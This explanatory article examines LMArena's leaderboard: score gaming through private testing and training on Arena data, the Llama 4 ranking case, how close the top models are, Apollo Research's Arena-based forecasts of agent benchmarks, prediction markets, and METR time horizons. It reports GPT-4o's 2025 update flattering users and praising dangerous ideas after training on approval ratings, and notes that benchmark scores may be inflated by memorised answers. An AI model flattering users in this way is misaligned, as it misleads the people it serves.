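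The size of the advantage is in dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another, which can't both be right. In a published reply, Arena's organisers objected that the simulation rests on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. They estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote. Their estimate is more convincing as a measure of pure luck, because new voters won't repeat the chance patterns in earlier votes. But even 11 points would lift the fifteenth model in the current ranking level with the sixth.

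Companies also learn from the prompts that users send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7%. To measure the data's effect, they trained versions of a model with different amounts of it. When Arena data rose from zero to 70% of the training mix, the model's win rate on a related test called ArenaHard more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model gained little on other tasks.

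LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts with a language model as the judge, so the 112% gain may not carry over to human votes. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That correlation could break down once developers train for the test, so the true gain in votes is unknown. Still, the lack of improvement elsewhere suggests that a model can get better at Arena's prompts without becoming more capable in general.

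### The Llama 4 case

A version of a model tuned for conversation can rank far above the one that is released. In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had an Arena score of 1,417, which put it in second place. That score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the model that people could download. The released model came 32nd when LMArena tested it, and was 260th in November 2026.

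According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since September 2025 LMArena has marked scores based on pre-release tests as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public model. This lets later votes correct a score raised by lucky early ones, but a company can still train the released model to please Arena's users.

### What happens when a company trains on approval

OpenAI had a related problem with its own users that same month. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and people soon posted examples of the model praising foolish or dangerous ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

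In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the signal that normally limited flattery. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were good.

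Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings resemble Arena votes in that both are quick judgments of a reply by the person who asked for it, though they are not the same thing and OpenAI did not blame the Arena. People can favor a reply because it compliments them, even though an assistant that approved of everything would leave them worse off. Training a model on many small signs of approval can therefore improve its ratings while making it less useful.

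### Can users still tell the best models apart?

The differences at the top of the ranking are now tiny. The table shows win rates calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula from scores in Arena's text ranking of 22 November 2026. If the scores are adjusted for style, the win rates apply to replies of similar style.

| Model | Rank | Arena score | Leader's expected win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
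| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1 | 1,527 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2 | 1,520 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 5 | 1,507 | 53% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 15 | 1,493 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | outside the top 15 | 1,436 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | outside the top 15 | 1,305 | 78% |

Someone who compared the first-ranked and fifteenth-ranked models would prefer the first only 55% of the time. It would take about 400 direct votes to show that this preference wasn't chance, and about 9,400 to confirm the first model's 7-point lead over the second. Arena collects enough votes to attempt this, but with leads this small, minor disturbances matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Huang and others, in which dropping a handful of votes could change which model came first. Those votes would have to be particularly influential, since losing a few at random should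 hardly matter.

Close scores could mean that the models are about equally good, or that users don't notice how they differ. How close the scores are depends partly on the prompts. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 and a weaker model, Llama-2-70B, respond to 30 prompts from each of several subjects, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming a game in Python, but only 53.3% on recommending films. Most people's everyday questions may now reveal similarly little difference between the leading models.

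Other rankings suggest that this is happening. Epoch AI's *Models* ranks systems by a capability index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI has six of the top ten places and Anthropic has the other four. The leader is the model OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, the day it launched GPT-6 Astra. Arena added Astra to its text ranking eight days later, yet by late November no OpenAI model was in the top 15. Epoch AI's list may not have included the newest Gemini models, which would explain why Google is missing from its top ten but not why OpenAI was missing from Arena's top 15.

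OpenAI's older models are also in an odd order on Arena. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, is 96th and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o is 101st, while GPT-5 in its high-effort setting, which OpenAI released six months after GPT-4.5 as a more capable model, is 113th. These places may be only a few points apart, because many models have similar scores. But if votes closely followed ability at difficult work, GPT-5 should be clearly ahead of both. Users may prefer the older models' manner, or may rarely ask for anything that needs GPT-5's reasoning.

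To get more information from harder prompts, Arena introduced a ranking in November 2025 based on the 5.5% of prompts it considers expert-level, along with eight rankings for occupations such as law and medicine. Arena says the expert prompts separate models more sharply. But the leaders can still be close. In the November 2026 ranking for software and IT, Gemini 4 Carbon led by a single point after three million votes.

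The choice of task can also change the winner. In Arena's creative-writing ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 comes first with a score of 1,525, although it is eighth overall, and Meta's Muse Wonder falls from fourth overall to twelfth. The overall ranking therefore reflects one particular mix of requests.

That mixture changed in 2026. Since March, Arena has interrupted 10% of its ordinary one-model chats to show users replies from two models, and since 12 May it has counted the resulting votes. These prompts tend to be longer and harder, and come after some earlier conversation. Arena found that these voters favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. It added terms to the formula to cancel both effects, much as style control does for length. The change should make the votes more informative about difficult work, but it can also alter a model's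 score when the model is unchanged.

In June 2026 Arena also launched a ranking for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and no longer relied on votes alone. The new ranking uses data on what users do, such as whether they download the finished file, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. Arena has had to fix these measures too. Until September, the score for responding to corrections counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model earned no credit for getting everything right the first time and had more chances to pass if it made more mistakes.

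## Can Arena scores forecast what models will do next?

Almost every important language model gets an Arena score soon after its release, so the scores form a long public series that a forecaster can extend. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used them to predict how well models would work as agents about a year later. An agent is a model with added software, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands.

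The study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made forecasts for three agent benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves one if its code passes the tests.
- Cybench has tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions.
- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's solution gets 1.

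### From release date to agent performance

The method has two steps. The first fits a straight line to the Arena scores of the best models over time:

*R*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*

Here *R* is the best model's Arena score at date *t*, and *b* is the number of points that the best score gains per unit of time. The second step converts an Arena score into a success rate with an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

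success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*R* − *R*₀)))

*R*₀ is the Arena score at which a model would solve half the tasks, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. If *R*₀ is 1,300 and *k* is 0.02, going from a score of 1,300 to 1,350 raises the success rate from 50% to 73%, but going from 1,450 to 1,500 raises it only from 95% to 98%.

Putting the first formula into the second gives an S-shaped curve over time, which a forecaster could also fit directly to agents' results. Using Arena scores as an intermediate step helps because few models lead at any one time, and even fewer of those have been tested as agents. A forecaster can fit the first formula, a straight line, using leading models that nobody has tested as agents, and the second, an S-shaped curve, using weaker models that never led.

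Apollo Research compared six methods of predicting benchmark results. Two predicted them directly, either from a model's release date or from the amount of computation used to train it. The other four used the same inputs to predict an intermediate measure, either the Arena score or PC-1, and then predicted benchmark results from that measure. PC-1 is a single number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks, and earlier work found that it explains about 80% of the variation in those results.

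To choose a method, the researchers ran a backtest, which checks predictions against known results, on 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard of open models. Apollo Research calls the route from release date through Arena score "competitive", and chose it partly because the data were easy to get. Companies often keep the amount of training computation secret, and PC-1 requires comparable benchmark results for every model. The backtest supports using the Arena score, but it doesn't show that the score predicts better than the alternatives. The six benchmarks were also question-and-answer tests, and the evidence for agents was thinner. The SWE-bench forecast, for example, used 17 models that the researchers had run with a simple scaffold, plus results from public leaderboards.

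### The forecasts for January 2026

Apollo Research made separate forecasts for ordinary agents, which use a basic scaffold, and heavily engineered agents, whose developers have tuned the scaffold, tools and instructions to get the best possible result. RE-Bench had no public results for engineered agents, so Apollo forecast only how ordinary agents would perform on it.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best results at the end of 2025 and the median predictions of 421 people surveyed about the same benchmarks. For ordinary agents, a chart on programmer Simon Willison's blog has a figure from early 2026. It comes from a leaderboard where, according to SWE-bench, every model uses the same minimal scaffold and can only type commands.

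| | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, ordinary agent | 54% | 55% | 0.73 |
| Result, ordinary agent | 76.8% | – | – |
| Forecast, engineered agent | 87% | 66% | – |
| Best result, any agent | 80.9% | 82% | 1.13 |
| Survey median | 88% | 62% | 1.1 |

The forecast for engineered agents on SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high. The others were too low, by 16 points for engineered agents on Cybench and by 23 for ordinary agents on SWE-bench Verified. The RE-Bench forecast was the least accurate. It implied a gain of 0.12 in a year from the best score at the end of 2024, which was 0.61, but the actual score rose by 0.52 to 1.13. This comparison is a little unfair to the forecast, because 1.13 is the best result from any agent and covers only five of the seven problems.

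Apollo Research had warned that this might happen. Nearly all the models in its data had improved through pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By early 2025 companies were getting large gains by training models to reason at length before answering, and a trend fitted to older models couldn't reflect those gains. Some of its researchers said at the time that they thought the forecasts were too conservative.

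Survey respondents did about as well as the formula on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and much better on RE-Bench. On the first two, their predictions were within four points of the formula's forecasts for engineered agents and were wrong in the same directions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports a similar error in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. Three benchmarks over one year are too few to say whether the formula or a crowd forecasts better.

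The study also predicted that engineered agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. This forecast was nearly exact: insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an unofficial list, shows Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April. The study predicted an expert-level score of 1.0 on RE-Bench around December 2026, and a model reached it about a year earlier. That was still within the forecast's interval, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be much use for planning.

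Apollo Research expected ordinary agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028, but they did so at least sixteen months earlier. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had scored 97% with the same kind of minimal scaffold by 1 September 2026.

### Why ordinary agents caught up

The study forecast a 33-point gap between ordinary and engineered agents on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with the minimal scaffold, and There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Anthropic's own figure as 80.9%, so the real gap for that model was about 4 points.

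Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also found the gap shrinking on a related benchmark. GPT-5 scored 25 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, than with a plain command line, but for GPT-5.4 the difference was only 4 points. Developers have presumably trained newer models to do much of what a good scaffold used to do for them. Small models still need the help, and the smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 52% with Codex and 37% without it.

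The Arena score can't predict this change, because votes on chat replies contain no information about scaffolds. A forecaster has to decide which kind of agent the question is about and separately guess how quickly the gap will close.

### A benchmark with faulty tests

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

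Those faulty tests affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. They could explain why the best score at the end of 2025 was lower than both the formula and the crowd had predicted. In its review of the survey, Epoch AI doubted that flawed questions were holding scores near 80%, but it relied on estimates that only 5% to 10% of the questions had errors.

The very high scores of 2026, by contrast, may be too high. If Vals AI used all 500 problems with their original tests, Claude Opus 5 failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. This is possible without cheating, because a faulty test doesn't reject every correct solution, but it is much easier for a model that has memorized the original fix. The forecast of 90% by March 2026 may therefore have come true partly because models had been trained on the answers.

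A high score is also weaker evidence of useful work than it seems. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog cites research by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. METR found that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the benchmark's tests.

### Arena scores after 2025

Nobody seems to have repeated Apollo Research's study with data from 2026, but the Arena's own figures suggest that the method would now work badly. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings by the Chinese news site IT之家, lists Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, as still seventh in the week of 23 to 29 November, with 1,503 points to the leader's 1,527.

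All the models above Claude Opus 4.6 came out later, so the best score rose by 24 points in about nine months. A 24-point lead means users would prefer the newer model about 53% of the time. The margin of error on the difference is about 10 points either way, but even a 34-point rise would be slow compared with the fifteen months to August 2024, when the average model on the site gained about 220 points.

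Arena's scale hasn't shifted enough to hide faster progress. IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,504 points for 5 to 11 October. Over the next seven weeks, to late November, its score fell by one point and the top score rose by two, from 1,525 to 1,527.

A straight line through these scores would predict very little progress in agents, yet agents improved a great deal in 2026. To match the agents' results, a forecaster would have to make the S-shaped curve so steep that a few Arena points, which could easily be noise or a change of style, would change the forecast greatly. *Towards Tractable and High-Resolution Agent Capability Forecasting*, a research proposal, raises the more general objection that scores like these may miss much of what agents do, such as using tools and responding to a changing environment.

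A more specialised Arena ranking might forecast progress better. In the front-end ranking, where users judge models on web development, the first and tenth models were 77 points apart in late November, compared with 26 in the text ranking. If both rankings use the same scale, users would prefer the first model to the tenth about 61% of the time for web development and 54% for text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was sixth for web development, although OpenAI had no model at the top of the text ranking. The front-end ranking covers work closer to what coding agents do, but no one has published a test of whether it predicts their results.

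### Betting on first place

Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, two websites that run markets on future events, also forecast Arena results. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 66 cents implies a chance of about 66%. The markets' titles refer to the "best" or "top" AI model, but the payout depends on a much narrower question.

Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December* gives the rules for one such market. The market was settled using the Arena's text ranking at noon New York time on 31 December 2025, and the winner was the company whose model had the highest score with style control on. If two companies tied, the one whose name came first alphabetically would win.

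Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of December* describes a market on second place that used the same ranking at the same moment, but with style control off. It ranked models rather than companies, so one company could be both best and second best. In late November 2026, Google's models held the first three places.

Models can also tie. In that ranking, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder both had 1,512 points. If they had shared first place on a settlement date and no finer score had separated them, Google would have won because it comes before Meta alphabetically. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026* has the same alphabetical rule as a last resort. If the ranking's website fails, that market stays open until the ranking is back online, and uses another source if the ranking never returns.

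These markets forecast which company will be in first place at one moment, not how capable its model will be or whether any model will be able to do a particular task. If every model improved by the same amount, the winner wouldn't change. A trader has to consider which companies will release a model before the deadline, how quickly the Arena will list it and how much Arena users will like its style.

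Prediction market prices can be badly wrong if traders fail to anticipate one product launch. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) reports that on 14 August, Kalshi's market for the end of 2026 gave Anthropic a 66.2% chance, OpenAI 14.5% and xAI 9.4%, with Google outside the top three. Traders had exchanged more than $8.7 million of contracts. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September and Gemini 4 Carbon four weeks later. If Google keeps its lead until 31 December, the August price for Anthropic will have a poor Brier score of 0.44.

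A market that settles on a test with right answers instead of votes can still have most of these limits. 蕃新聞's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) describes a Kalshi market on which company will lead the coding section of LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly rewrites its questions so that models can't memorise the answers. In late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, about two points ahead of OpenAI's best model. Traders gave Anthropic a nearly 60% chance, while the median forecast of an eight-member expert panel was 35% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI. Most of the panel thought the result could depend on whether OpenAI released another Codex model by the end of the year. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company without a contract would win, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing.

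There seems to be no published record of how accurate the Arena markets have been. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* describes how Polymarket settles disagreements between traders about an outcome, though none of its examples concerns the Arena. Holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on who was right, and those who hold more UMA get more votes. In nearly one in five disputes over a year, at least one voter had money on the result. Polymarket says only 0.2% of its contracts go to such a vote. Disputes are probably even less likely when a number on a web page decides the outcome, but a website failure or a change in the ranking's default settings could still cause one.

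### The Epoch index and METR's time horizon

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a better basis for extrapolating ability than the Arena score. It draws on dozens of benchmarks and can compare models that weren't all tested on the same ones. Epoch AI can also add harder benchmarks when the old ones become too easy.

The index has risen steadily enough that a straight line has forecast it well so far. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data up to December 2025, found that the best score was rising about 15 points a year. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, so that rate implied about 166 by September 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) scores the new model at 167. This is only one successful forecast, but over a similar period the top of the Arena's text ranking barely moved.

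The index would be a natural replacement for the Arena score in the two-step method. A forecaster would still need the second step, because a point on the index has no obvious meaning in terms of tasks. They would also have to leave the target benchmark out of the index, or the two would correlate partly because one contains the other.

The Arena and a combined index sometimes agree about which model is best. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon also took first place in October on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic had led that index for most of the year.

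METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is human working time. METR measures how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that take a person four hours. The horizon has grown exponentially, so a forecaster can use

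*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *h*₀ is the horizon now, *t* is the time from now and *d* is the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives about four months for a stricter version that requires 80% success.

Those two rates soon give very different forecasts. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours when METR evaluated it in March 2026. Starting from exactly 16 hours, the longest horizon in November would be 64 hours with a four-month doubling time and about 107 hours with an 89-day one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks, so METR can't yet tell which rate is closer.

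| Measure | What a forecaster can extrapolate | Where it reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Arena score | How often users prefer one model's replies to another's | When users notice little difference between the best models |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Overall progress across many benchmarks | When the best models score near the maximum even on the hardest benchmarks |
| METR time horizon | The length of task that a model completes half the time | At about 16 hours with the current tasks |

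METR could raise its limit by adding longer tasks, but that is slow and expensive because skilled people have to do the tasks as well. Time horizons may also become less useful as tasks get longer. AI Productivity reports that the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra expects horizons of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, but also thinks that the concept "starts to break down" at that length. Several people, or several copies of a model, can split a project that would take one person 100 hours, so that figure no longer determines how soon the work could be finished.
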